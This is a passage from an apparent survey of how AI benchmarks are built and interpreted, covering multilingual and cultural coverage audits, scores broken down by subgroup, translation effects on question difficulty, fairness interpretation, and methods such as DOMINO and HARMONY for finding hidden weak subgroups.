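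The team released Global-MMLU in December 2024 with translations into 41 languages and the sensitivity labels, and the peer-reviewed version followed in July 2025. It is now a common multilingual test. Anthropic has included Global-MMLU results in a system card, the technical document that comes with a new model. Artificial Analysis' *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark*, a public leaderboard, uses the shorter version that NIST also analysed, and gives a score for each language and an average. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study of cultural knowledge in 13 languages, also used the labels to choose its culture-free comparison questions.

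### SimpleQA and Chatbot Arena

OpenAI released SimpleQA in October 2024 to test whether models get facts right. It has 4,326 short questions, each supposed to have a single indisputable answer. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, September 2026) audited all of them, along with 600 Chatbot Arena conversations.

They scored each question from 0 to 2 on six possible faults, so a higher total is worse:

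- It assumes a Western point of reference.
- Only English-language sources can settle it.
- It demands exactly one answer.
- It credits individuals for what groups did.
- It leaves out the Global South (roughly Africa, Latin America and much of Asia) or presents it through a colonial lens.
- It rules out oral or community knowledge.

The average total was 1.78 out of 12. Every question got one point because all the questions, and nearly all of their sources, are in English. Scoring was automatic, and two people checked 52 of the questions. Even after discussing their disagreements, they agreed less often than chance would predict on the faults about individuals and the Global South, so the results for those two faults are close to worthless.

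The rubric also penalises SimpleQA's format more than its coverage. A question about when a future president of Pakistan became speaker of the country's National Assembly scored 7, the highest and therefore worst total in the set, so adding more questions like it would make SimpleQA look worse. The team's own 50 questions averaged 0.64, but the team drew them from oral traditions, community knowledge and other areas that the rubric favours.

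SimpleQA has 362 questions about the Global South, or 8.4 percent of the set. Of these, 128 are about Colombia, including 117 about when a municipality was founded. Those 117 questions make up 2.70 percent of SimpleQA. Without the Colombian questions, the Global South's share falls to 5.4 percent.

Zahra and colleagues attribute the questions about founding dates to one contributor. This is a reasonable guess, but Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) point out in *SimpleQA Verified* that OpenAI's release did not identify the contributors. They had already reported the cluster, counting 119 questions.

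The cluster has little effect on the aggregate score, since it can change a model's accuracy by at most 2.7 points. Haas and colleagues cut SimpleQA by 38 percent by removing questions that shared a source or closely resembled one another, and the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 55.1 to 54.4. The cluster would matter much more if SimpleQA were used to compare regions, because almost a third of a model's score on the Global South would depend on questions about the founding dates of Colombian towns.

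In the Chatbot Arena sample, 76.3 percent of the conversations were in English, while English speakers make up 25.9 percent of internet users by the audit's estimate. A sample that matched the audit's estimates for internet users would have contained about 31 conversations in Arabic, 29 in Hindi and 26 in Indonesian, but this one contained only one in each language. The conversations come from a dataset released in 2023, so they don't describe the site's users today, and people who use chatbots may differ from internet users in general. But a somewhat different baseline would not close gaps this large.

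### Other audits of language and country

Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, surveyed 51 multilingual benchmarks containing 242 datasets in 219 languages. The 160 languages with the least digital text typically had tests for only one to three of the survey's 15 kinds of task, mostly translation and classifying texts by sentiment or topic. The ten languages with the most digital text had tests for a median of 14. Many languages appear in only one dataset, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for how many, reporting 36 percent in one place and 48 of the 219 languages (22 percent) in another.

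Builders had translated 56 percent of the material from English, counting each language in each dataset once. Translation is cheap and lets evaluators compare languages on the same items, but it also keeps the original choice of topics, as with MMLU. Writing new questions in each language avoids this but usually means covering fewer languages. For example, *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a counterpart to SimpleQA, contains 1,064 newly written questions in 11 language groups.

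Medical benchmarks are similarly concentrated. *InclusionMed* (2026) counted 388 of them, nearly all from 2025 and 2026. Judging by the first institution listed, 37 percent came from American institutions and 32 percent from Chinese ones, and 88 percent of all the benchmarks included English. The shares imply that 124 benchmarks came from China but only 69 included Chinese, so at least 55 of the Chinese-made benchmarks were entirely in other languages. The country that released a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to which patients or doctors could use it. Outsiders can't audit many of these benchmarks further, because 93 had no public materials for reproducing the results and another 80 restricted access.

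Even benchmarks written in English favour some English speakers. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, searched 11 well-known text benchmarks for spellings, dates, times and units that differ between countries. American forms were the majority in all 11, from 62.4 percent of the matches in the medical test MedQA to 94.4 percent in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. But only 7.6 percent of TruthfulQA's items contained any such form. When the researchers excluded spelling, American forms were still the majority in eight of the benchmarks.

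### Coverage in safety tests

Safety tests cover even fewer languages than tests of ability. In the 242 multilingual datasets, Uppadhyay and colleagues found only about 25 dataset-language combinations that tested safety or toxicity, nearly all in languages with plenty of digital text. They also examined the documents accompanying 23 model releases between 2024 and 2026. Four releases reported safety tests in several languages, and the other 19 either tested safety only in English or reported no safety tests.

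Claims about whole collections can hide gaps in single languages. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) examines the Hausa, Swahili and French parts of 21 safety resources separately. It reports no material on self-harm or sexual content originally written in Hausa or Swahili. A developer could therefore correctly state that a safety collection includes Swahili even if it has no items on suicide originally written in Swahili. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) begins to address such gaps by sorting African languages into four levels of readiness for future safety benchmarks.

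### Missing groups and weak performance

An audit can show that nobody has tested how well models serve a group, but not that models serve it badly. Models could behave well even in a language that no safety benchmark includes.

Predicting models' scores from the content of the items is risky. In the full MMLU sample, 28 percent of the questions were culturally sensitive, and models did better on these, on average, than on the rest. This was apparently because most of the sensitive questions came from the humanities and social sciences, where models were stronger than in science and medicine. On Global-MMLU Lite, which has a different selection of questions, models did worse on the sensitive ones.

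Finding out whether a model's behavior varies across subgroups or contexts requires running the model. For example, *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) gave a small Llama model the same 75 harmful requests in six languages. The model gave no unsafe replies in English, but it gave 35 unsafe replies to the 375 requests in the other five languages.

Whether a gap matters also depends on the target population. Chatbot Arena's English share looks too high if that population is the world's internet users, but it might be reasonable for a company whose customers all write in English.

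### Benchmarks of a narrow skill

The builder of a narrow benchmark can reply that it was not meant to represent a population. A test of organic chemistry doesn't need questions from every country in proportion to its population, and a stress test should contain more hard cases than everyday use does. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which describes a multilingual safety testing exercise, makes the related point that a benchmark can be a valid measure of its subject without fully representing every topic and unusual case.

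This is a good reply as long as people who quote the score keep to the narrow claim, and benchmark builders mostly do. The reviewers for *Measuring what Matters* judged the claims consistent with the builders' own definitions in 435 cases and inconsistent in 18, and they agreed well with one another on this question. They considered GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but were concerned about people treating it as a test of logical reasoning. Similarly, Zahra and colleagues accept that OpenAI was open about SimpleQA's narrow scope, but object to treating the score as a measure of what a model knows in general.

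Even a benchmark for a narrow skill can cover the range of relevant problems badly. Many developers test models on AIME, an American mathematics competition that does not allow calculators. *Measuring what Matters* points out that the competition's problem writers therefore choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't show that a model can solve the same kinds of problems with large numbers.

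The marking can also favour some users on a test that has nothing to do with culture. Nayeem and Rafiei took correct answers to questions from DROP, a reading comprehension test, and rewrote them with another spelling, date format or time format. The official exact-match score fell from 100 to 33.3 percent, so a model can lose marks for adapting its answer to a British reader. They had few suitable answers, so the true drop for answers of this kind could be anywhere from 36 to 92 points. Most DROP answers contain nothing to rewrite in this way.

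It is hard to judge whether a benchmark's coverage is good enough for its purpose if its builders don't say precisely what that purpose is. Nayeem and Rafiei checked the documentation of their 11 text benchmarks and five collections of captioned images. All 16 described where their content came from in enough detail for an outsider to check. All 16 also mentioned an intended use or audience, but none described it in enough detail to check whether the items matched it.

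## Scores broken down by known subgroups

Disaggregated evaluation takes very little extra work once the results exist and the items are labeled by subgroup. It measures differences in performance between groups that reading the items can only suggest. The main difficulty is interpreting a gap between two groups.

### Faces and skin types

The best-known early example is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled each by sex and skin type. IBM's program misclassified 12.1 percent of the faces, but its error rate was 0.3 percent for lighter-skinned men and 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women. The rate was 20.3 percent for all women and 22.4 percent for all darker-skinned people,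 so a breakdown by sex or skin type alone would have missed how high it was for darker-skinned women.

When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women had halved to 17.0 percent, and Microsoft's had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percent. Amazon's program, which the first audit had left out, misclassified 31.4 percent of these women. IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw its feature for classifying people by sex. Breakdowns by subgroup have since become common in research.

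### Sorting 54 benchmarks by subject

Each benchmark tends to have its own labels, which makes it hard to combine results from several benchmarks. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) addresses this with BenchHub, a collection of 839,000 items from 54 benchmarks in ten languages. A language model converts each benchmark to a common format. A smaller model then labels every item by subject, by the skill it requires (knowledge, reasoning or a value judgement) and by whether it concerns a particular culture. There are six broad subjects and 64 narrower ones. Users can select items by label across the benchmarks to assemble a test of, say, legal reasoning.

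The labelling model got the subject right for 87 percent of 307 items with known categories, and it was more accurate on skill and culture. It made more mistakes on items that span several subjects.

The labels show that a benchmark's name can be a loose description of its contents. About 65 percent of the English items fall outside their benchmark's advertised subjects. ToolBench, which tests whether models can use software tools, includes questions that require knowing the past rosters of American basketball teams. KMMLU, a Korean counterpart to MMLU, is 76 percent science and technology, while more than half of the English MMLU is humanities and social science. A model that scores lower on KMMLU than on MMLU could therefore be weaker in Korean or just weaker in science.

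BenchHub tested 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on about 33,000 English items. In 31 of the 105 pairs of models, the model that scored higher in science scored lower in the art and sports category. Across the six subjects, the median gap between a model's best and worst ranks was five places.

Two of the models had the same average on random samples of the items but quite different profiles. Their scores are in percent.

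| Items | Qwen3-14B | Mistral-Small-3.2-24B |
|---|---|---|
| Random mix | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| Science | 79.0 | 71.4 |
| Technology | 66.9 | 66.6 |
| Humanities and social science | 65.4 | 68.2 |
| Culture | 55.9 | 63.6 |
| Art and sports | 45.8 | 61.1 |
| Social intelligence | 53.1 | 47.7 |

Someone choosing a model to answer questions in a museum would want the Mistral model, while a physics teacher would probably prefer the Qwen model. On a test made up only of science and art-and-sports items, the Mistral model has the higher average if more than a third of the items are about art and sports.

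The mix of subjects can also change which model ranks first. On random samples, Qwen3-Next-80B led the smaller Qwen3-30B by 73.4 to 72.6. When the team matched the samples to Chatbot Arena's mix of subjects, the smaller model led by 74.4 to 72.7.

Some of the larger gaps in these results probably reflect problems with the items or the marking rather than differences in ability. Qwen3-4B scored 66.4 percent on English coding items, while Qwen3-32B, a model from the same family with eight times as many parameters, scored 27.8 percent. It seems more likely that the larger model's answers didn't fit the marking rules than that it is so much worse at programming. No model scored above 6.5 percent on Korean questions about sport, which also suggests a problem with the items or the marking.

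In one such case, Gemma3-4B failed to put 98 percent of its Korean answers in the requested format, compared with 13 percent of its English ones, and the original marking counted those answers as wrong. After the team improved the program that extracts answers, only about 1 percent remained unreadable. Failing to follow formatting instructions in Korean is a real weakness, but a subject breakdown would make it look like ignorance of Korean history or law. The correction barely changed the models' overall rankings.

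Labelling errors usually make groups look more alike because they mix the groups together. When the team randomly corrupted 30 percent of the subject labels, the share of model pairs that changed order between subjects fell from 29.5 to 15.6 percent. The existing errors in BenchHub's labels may therefore be hiding some of the variation between subjects.

### Separating language from local knowledge

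Suppose a model does worse on questions about Greek history when they are in Greek than when they are in English. A breakdown by language can't show whether the model recalls less of the history when working in Greek or is just worse at reading Greek.

*The Masked Advantage* tries to do so for 13 languages and 79 models, using two sets of questions. The general set consists of 2,058 Global-MMLU questions that require no cultural knowledge. The local set comes from benchmarks built on exams and other local sources, and native speakers kept only the questions that depend on knowledge of the country. Each model answered both sets in English and in the local language.

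The team compared abilities instead of percentages, because percentages are misleading when one set is harder. A fall from 95 to 90 percent and a fall from 55 to 50 percent are both 5 points, but the first doubles the number of errors. On the log-odds scale, the first fall is 0.75 and the second is 0.20. As in the simple version of NIST's mixed model, the log odds of a correct answer are the ability minus the difficulty. Every question has one difficulty, which stays the same in both languages. Every AI model has a separate ability for each combination of question set and language. Three gaps follow:

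GlobalGap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on general questions

LocalGap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on local questions

KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

The subtraction works if weak command of the local language lowers a model's score by the same amount, P, on both sets. The GlobalGap is then −P. If asking in the local language also raises the score on the local set by K, because it makes local knowledge easier to access, the LocalGap is K − P. Subtracting the GlobalGap from the LocalGap leaves K.

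For example, suppose a model's ability on general questions is 1.5 in English and 0.7 in Greek, and its ability on local questions is 0.5 in English and 0.4 in Greek. The GlobalGap is −0.8 and the LocalGap is −0.1, so the model does slightly better in English even on questions about Greece. But the drop from English to Greek is much smaller on those questions than on general ones, and the resulting KnowledgeGap of +0.7 is the masked advantage in the paper's title.

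In the main comparison, which covers some of the models, the average GlobalGap was −0.79, and no model did better on general questions in any of the 13 local languages than in English. With a gap of this size, a model that scored 80 percent in English would score about 64 percent in the local language on equally difficult questions. The LocalGap was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. The KnowledgeGap was positive for 98 percent of model-language combinations.

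The team also grouped the languages by how much digital text exists in them.

| Languages, from least to most digital text | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

The penalty for switching from English shrinks steadily as the amount of text grows, but the KnowledgeGap shows no clear trend. Four commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had some of the smallest penalties, and they answered most local questions better in the local language without any correction.

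The LocalGap matters more than the KnowledgeGap to someone choosing which language to use. With a typical model in the study, a person asking about Telugu customs would still get better answers in English. The KnowledgeGap is more useful to a developer because it suggests that the model already has much of the knowledge but needs better Telugu to use it.

Five models, each adapted to one language, partly fit this explanation. All five did better on local questions in that language than in English, and all had a smaller penalty on general questions than ordinary models. But the KnowledgeGap rose only for the Greek and Polish models and fell slightly for the Persian and Arabic ones.

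### The direction of translation

The study has a weakness in how it pairs the questions. The general questions were originally in English, and the team used versions translated into the local languages. The local questions went in the other direction, with Claude Sonnet 4 translating them into English. If translation makes questions harder, it lowers the local-language scores on the general set and the English scores on the local set. Writing t₁ and t₂ for these two losses gives

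GlobalGap = −P − t₁

LocalGap = K − P + t₂

KnowledgeGap = K + t₁ + t₂

Both losses increase the KnowledgeGap, which averages about 0.75 over the 13 languages. A loss of about 0.38 in each direction would produce that average even if K were zero. A loss of that size would lower a score of 70 percent to about 61 percent.

Native speakers checked the English translations of the local questions, found serious errors in at most 7 percent of them for any language, and removed every translation they did not rate as good. Even a faithful translation can make a question harder, though, for example by replacing a well-known phrase from a poem with a paraphrase. If the original questions leaked into training data, models would also have an advantage in English on the general set and in the local language on the local set.

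Differences between AI models are better evidence that K is real, since all the models answered the same translations. Six Chinese models had an average KnowledgeGap of 1.44 in Chinese, compared with 0.74 for the other models. Two models from the United Arab Emirates averaged 1.25 in Arabic, compared with 0.65 for the others. Translation quality alone can't easily explain these differences, although Chinese developers may also have trained on more Chinese exam questions. The finding that a model's origin matters is therefore better supported than the figure of 98 percent.

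A better control would be general questions from the same local exams, translated into English the same way. The loss t₂ would then affect both gaps and cancel out. The native speakers' job was to reject questions that didn't depend on local knowledge, so some of the material for this test may already exist.

### Does a translated question keep its difficulty?

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested the assumption that a question is equally difficult in every language. They used results from about 100 AI models on two translated benchmarks, the mathematics test MGSM in 11 languages and a 400-question selection from Global-MMLU in seven. For each language, they separately fitted item response theory models, which are statistical models that estimate ability and question difficulty together.

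Items partly kept their order of difficulty when translated. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is an identical order, agreement between languages was 0.54 for MGSM and between 0.51 and 0.66 for the subjects in Global-MMLU. Difficulty was still the most stable property of an item, and it changed much less between languages than how sharply the item separated strong models from weak ones.

Dhar and colleagues compared the difficulty of single items across languages, after adjusting for some languages being harder overall. To make the adjustment, they took the quarter of the items whose rank varied least between languages and used them to align each language's scale with the English one. They then tested whether each remaining item was harder or easier than its English version. On average, the difference was statistically significant for 48.3 percent of the tested MGSM items and 31.8 percent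 of the tested Global-MMLU items. For Global-MMLU, the share ranged from 21 percent in Spanish to 69 percent in Swahili. The average size of the difference, over all tested items, was 1.14 on the log-odds scale for MGSM and 1.50 for Global-MMLU.

So the assumption in *The Masked Advantage* is false for many individual questions, at least for the models tested, all of which had fewer than 20 billion parameters. The gaps it reports may still be right, because if translation makes some questions harder and others easier, the changes largely cancel across 2,058 questions. They cancel less fully in the smaller local sets, such as the 73 questions in Japanese, where random shifts of this size could move the average by about 0.2.

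A shift that affects all the questions in a set would matter more, but Dhar and colleagues' method can't detect it. If every question becomes 0.4 harder in Swahili, the results are the same as if every model were 0.4 worse at Swahili. The alignment step removes this shared shift, which would include the losses t₁ and t₂.

Science questions aren't a safe choice for the control set either. In item-level results, Dhar and colleagues found significant shifts in 45 percent of the science, technology and mathematics items and only 24 percent of the humanities items. They concluded that scientific items are more stable in translation because science and medicine kept their order of difficulty better than other subjects. However, a subject's items can stay in roughly the same order while the gaps in difficulty between them change.

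### Gaps that the best possible predictor would have

The studies above all try to explain why a score differs between groups. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) object more generally to treating such differences as evidence of a faulty or unfair model. They study programs that predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient has a disease. Even the best possible predictor, trained on unlimited and representative data, will usually score differently in groups whose data differ.

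Suppose a program looks for a disease in medical scans. The best possible prediction is right 95 percent of the time on sharp scans but only 60 percent on blurred ones, because a blurred image doesn't contain enough information. Sharp scans make up 80 percent of the scans in group A and 40 percent in group B.

Accuracy in group A = 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88 percent

Accuracy in group B = 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 60 = 74 percent

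The program does equally well on the same kind of scan in both groups, so the 14-point gap comes entirely from the different mix of scans in each group. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the inputs differ between the groups but relate to the correct answers in the same way. The clinic could reduce the gap by buying better scanners for group B. Replacing the program wouldn't help, because no other program could do better with these scans.

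Under label shift, by contrast, the disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both. In one of the simulations by Pfohl and colleagues, 50 percent of one group and 10 percent of the other are positive cases. The program receives a single measurement, which follows a bell curve centred on +1 for positive cases and −1 for negative ones. If false positives and false negatives count equally, these settings imply the following results, in percent, for the best possible predictor.

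| Predictor | Group | Positive cases caught | Negative cases cleared | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know the group | 50% positive | 72 | 92 | 82 |
| Doesn't know the group | 10% positive | 72 | 92 | 90 |
| Knows the group | 50% positive | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| Knows the group | 10% positive | 46 | 98 | 93 |

The predictor that isn't given group membership is equally accurate in both groups on positive cases, and also on negative cases. Its overall accuracy still differs by 8 points between the groups, only because it classifies negative cases more accurately than positive ones and one group has a higher proportion of negative cases.

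Giving the predictor each person's group raises its accuracy in both groups. But in the group where the disease is rare, it now needs stronger evidence to predict a positive case, and it misses more than half of the positive cases. An evaluator who looked only at overall accuracy would think the predictor served this group better, while one who looked only at the share of positive cases caught would think it was biased against the group, even though it makes fewer errors there than any alternative. A hospital that considers a missed disease worse than a false alarm should set a lower threshold, which would change the figures again.

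### Comparing like with like

The remedy that Pfohl and colleagues propose is to compare groups after giving them the same mix of cases. The evaluator picks a variable that might explain the gap, such as scan quality, and reweights the results for the whole population until its mix matches the group's. The test statistic is

T = the group's actual score − the reweighted score of the whole population

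In the scan example, if the whole population had group B's mix of scan quality, it would score 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 60 = 74. That equals group B's actual score, so T is zero and scan quality explains the gap. If T were well below zero, the program would do worse for group B even on scans of similar quality.

The right variable to match on depends on why the groups differ. Under covariate shift, matching the inputs removes the gap. Under label shift, matching the outcomes (comparing positive cases with positive cases and negative with negative) removes it, but only if the predictor doesn't use group membership. If the same input means different things in different groups, neither kind of matching generally removes the gap. Matching people by predicted risk still removes it if the predictor is the best possible in each group.

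Pfohl and colleagues applied the method to California census data, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. Matching on characteristics such as age, education and occupation explained much of the difference in performance between groups when the task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. It generally didn't when the task was to predict whether someone had public health insurance. Using race or ethnicity also improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that people with similar characteristics had different chances of coverage depending on their race or ethnicity.

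A zero after matching doesn't prove that a program is good enough. Suppose the developers trained the scan program on very few blurred images, and it gets only 50 percent of them right when 60 percent was possible. Accuracy falls to 86 percent in group A and 68 percent in group B, so the gap widens from 14 to 18 points. T is still zero, because the program handles blurred scans equally badly in both groups. Pfohl and colleagues warn about this and recommend reporting the matched comparison alongside the ordinary breakdown.

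### Cases that never reach the data

Matching also can't correct for cases that are missing from the data for reasons related to the outcome. Pfohl and colleagues simulate a dataset that includes 80 percent of the negative cases in both groups, but half of the positive cases in one group and a quarter in the other. This gap between the groups could occur if sick people in the second group were less likely to see a doctor.

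Suppose 40 of every 100 people in each group are ill. For every 100 people in the first group, the records then contain 20 ill people and 48 healthy ones, an apparent disease rate of 29 percent. For the second group, they contain 10 ill people and 48 healthy ones, an apparent rate of 17 percent. A program that learns these rates will underestimate the risk in both groups, and by more in the second. When the evaluator tests it on other records from the same source, its predictions will look accurate for both groups. The evaluator can't detect the problem from those records alone and needs outside information about how people entered them.

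Selection does less harm when inclusion depends only on the inputs or only on group membership. The best possible predictor for each group then remains correct for the full population, although its average score can still change because the mix of cases has changed.

### What carries over to language models

Pfohl and colleagues tested their argument on simulated and census data, not on language models, and part of it applies less strongly to a typical benchmark. Medical outcomes are partly unpredictable, so even the best possible program makes errors. But a well-written exam question has a correct answer, so a perfect model would score 100 percent in every subgroup, and a gap between subgroups always means the model could improve on the weaker one.

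But current models aren't perfect, and the mix of items affects their scores in the same way, as it apparently did with the culturally sensitive questions in MMLU. A simple version of the matched comparison would compare those questions with others from the same subject. BenchHub's labels would allow a similar comparison for skill and answer format.

The LocalGap compares each model's answers to the same questions in both languages, whereas the KnowledgeGap compares two different sets of questions, which translation can affect unequally. For differences between people, the equivalent of the LocalGap is an experiment that changes only who appears to be asking the question.

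Whether to match questions by topic before comparing subgroups depends on the decision. Suppose a bank's chatbot handles disputed payments badly in every language, and Spanish-speaking customers mostly ask about those while English-speaking customers mostly ask about opening hours. Matching by topic would show no gap between the languages, so the bank would learn that improving the chatbot's Spanish won't help. The bank also needs the raw scores, which would show that Spanish-speaking customers get wrong answers more often, a problem it could fix by improving the answers about disputed payments.

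## Searching for weak subgroups that nobody labelled

Breaking a score down by subgroup can reveal a weakness only if someone has labelled the right subgroup. Hospitals record their patients' age and sex, but rarely whether an X-ray was blurred or showed a tube. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to find groups of related failures in a model's results without such labels.

### Hidden stratification in medical images

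*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term hidden stratification for unrecognised subsets of cases that can affect a model's performance. Its clearest example is a program that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The paper measures performance with the AUC, the probability that the program gives a random image with the condition a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect program gives 1.

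The program's overall AUC was 0.87. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains, and the AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. About 80 percent of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. A hospital would want the program for the untreated cases, which can be fatal.

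Reading through errors works only if a person can see the pattern and it occurs often enough to notice. Experts can instead list the important subtypes in advance and label the test set for all of them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a program that caught 98.1 percent of hip fractures, and found it caught only 90.0 percent of the subtle ones. But this method is slow, and it misses any subtype the experts don't think of.

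They also used k-means, a standard clustering method, to divide the images of collapsed lungs into clusters of similar images, then compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17 percent of the images in the high-error cluster and 84 percent in the low-error cluster, so a person looking at the two would have had a good chance of spotting the problem. The same method failed on a set of bone and joint X-rays. Metal hardware, which made abnormal images much easier for the model to recognise, appeared in 29 percent of the images in one cluster and 26 percent in the other.

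### Sorting cases by appearance and error

DOMINO, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced, is a more elaborate version of this idea. It first turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. The embeddings come from a separate model such as CLIP, which learned from images paired with text and can embed phrases in the same way. DOMINO then sorts the cases into groups by maximising

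Σ_i log Σ_j P(j) · P(z_i | j) · P(y_i | j)^γ · P(ŷ_i | j)^γ

P(j) is the share of cases in group j, z_i is the embedding of case i, y_i is its correct answer, and ŷ_i is the tested model's answer. Each group therefore has a typical appearance, a typical mix of correct answers and a typical mix of model answers. If γ is zero, the method groups cases by appearance alone. As γ rises, it increasingly groups cases by the kind of error they share, such as false alarms. Finally, DOMINO compares each group's average embedding with those of thousands of phrases and uses the closest phrase to describe the group.

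To find out how often this works, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test settings from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each contained a known group on which the model did poorly because the group was rare, had many wrong labels, or broke a correlation that the model relied on. DOMINO found the group in 36 percent of the settings, while earlier methods found it in at most 23 percent. The researchers warn that a search that finds nothing could give developers a false sense of security.

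The results depend heavily on which embedding is used to cluster cases. Several earlier methods used the tested model's own internal features. On photographs, these gave results nearly 15 percentage points worse than features from outside models, although the gap was much smaller when the weakness came from a misleading correlation. A likely reason, given in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), is that training pushes a network to ignore irrelevant variation in its inputs. If a network has learned to discard information about the scanner, clustering its features is unlikely to uncover failures that the scanner causes.

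### Discovered groups compared with age, sex and race

*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) begins with artificial groups because nobody knows the true hidden groups in a real dataset. The researchers added two marks, a hospital tag and a pattern of bright vertical lines, to chest X-rays for a program that detects enlarged hearts. Each mark appeared on training images of enlarged hearts with a probability of 0.6 to 0.8, and on the other training images with a probability of 0.4 to 0.2, so the program could learn to treat the marks as clues. In the test images, both marks were equally common with and without the condition, so the clues no longer worked.

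The two marks create four true subgroups. A breakdown by the lines alone missed most of the accuracy gap between these subgroups. Without labels for the marks, a simplified version of DOMINO found groups whose accuracies were close to those of the true subgroups. This was a fairly easy test because the marks were designed to have a strong effect.

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) then studied the unaltered X-rays more closely. The dataset has 223,228 images with unusually detailed patient records. The team formed 15 groups using one part of the data and measured the program's accuracy on 22,281 other images. The last row of the table leaves out the weakest of the 15 groups.

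| How the images were grouped | Range of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sex | 0.87 to 0.88 |
| Race (White, Black, Asian) | 0.83 to 0.87 |
| Age (up to 60, over 60) | 0.84 to 0.91 |
| All labelled groups, including other diseases and type of image | 0.80 to 0.94 |
| 15 discovered groups | 0.61 to 0.92 |
| 14 discovered groups | 0.76 to 0.92 |

The group with an accuracy of 0.61 accounts for most of the difference between the discovered and the labelled groups. The simplified DOMINO leaves the correct answers out of the formula but keeps the program's answers. This group consists almost entirely of images that the program had classified as showing an enlarged heart, so its accuracy is essentially the share of those positive answers that were right. Grouping all the positive answers together would give a similar figure, since the results for the full test set imply that roughly 58 percent of them were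 right.

Without this group, the discovered groups span 16 points and the labelled ones 14. The next two weakest groups, at 0.76 and 0.77, also contain unusually many positive answers. The 2025 study's most dramatic finding was a group of 738 skin lesions on which another program was only 5 percent accurate. All but 17 of those lesions were benign, so nearly all must have been false alarms. Such groups can help decide which answers a doctor should double-check, but they don't show that the program is worse for some kind of patient, because any imperfect program has such groups.

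Other groups are closer to the unlabelled weak subgroups the method is meant to find. One contained mostly men with a high body mass index, and the program detected only about 10 percent of the enlarged hearts in that group, compared with 47 percent in the whole test set. In another, Bissoto and colleagues noticed many pacemakers, which the dataset's records don't list. They retrained the program to do better on that group, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positive and negative cases) on images with pacemakers rose from 70.0 to 73.2 percent. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so a rise of this size could be chance.

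### HARMONY: one number for unevenness

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, apply clustering to language model benchmarks. They propose HARMONY, an index meant to show whether a model's average score is representative of its performance across a benchmark. They calculate it for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models from five families.

The method first compares the probabilities that a model gives to possible answers on different questions, and clusters the questions on which these are similar. It tries between 2 and 20 clusters and keeps the number that separates them best. Cluster i then has a share w_i of the questions and an accuracy a_i, and the model's overall accuracy is μ = Σ w_i · a_i. Each cluster gets a weight that shrinks with its distance from this average:

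K_i = exp(−((a_i − μ)/b)²)

p_i = w_i · K_i / Σ w_j · K_j

HARMONY is the entropy of these weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread, divided by its maximum for k clusters:

HARMONY = −(1/log k) Σ p_i · log p_i

It runs from 0, when one cluster has all the weight, to 1, when all clusters have equal weight. The constant b sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. We set b to 1.48 times the median distance of the cluster accuracies from their median, with a minimum of 2 percentage points.

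Forming the clusters from the model's own answers raises the same worry as the X-ray groups. However, Uzunoğlu and colleagues got similar results for the benchmarks when they clustered the questions by their text alone. Their method also identified paraphrases well in a purpose-built set of questions.

To test whether a low HARMONY score is a warning sign, the team removed questions that closely resembled others and recalculated the scores. This shrinks large clusters and usually raises HARMONY. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, which asks about biomedical research, often by a statistically significant amount. Accuracy on PubMedQA therefore depends more on how many questions of each kind the benchmark includes. But the team removed up to half of the questions from benchmarks with low HARMONY and as few as 5 percent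 from those with high HARMONY, which could explain part of the contrast.

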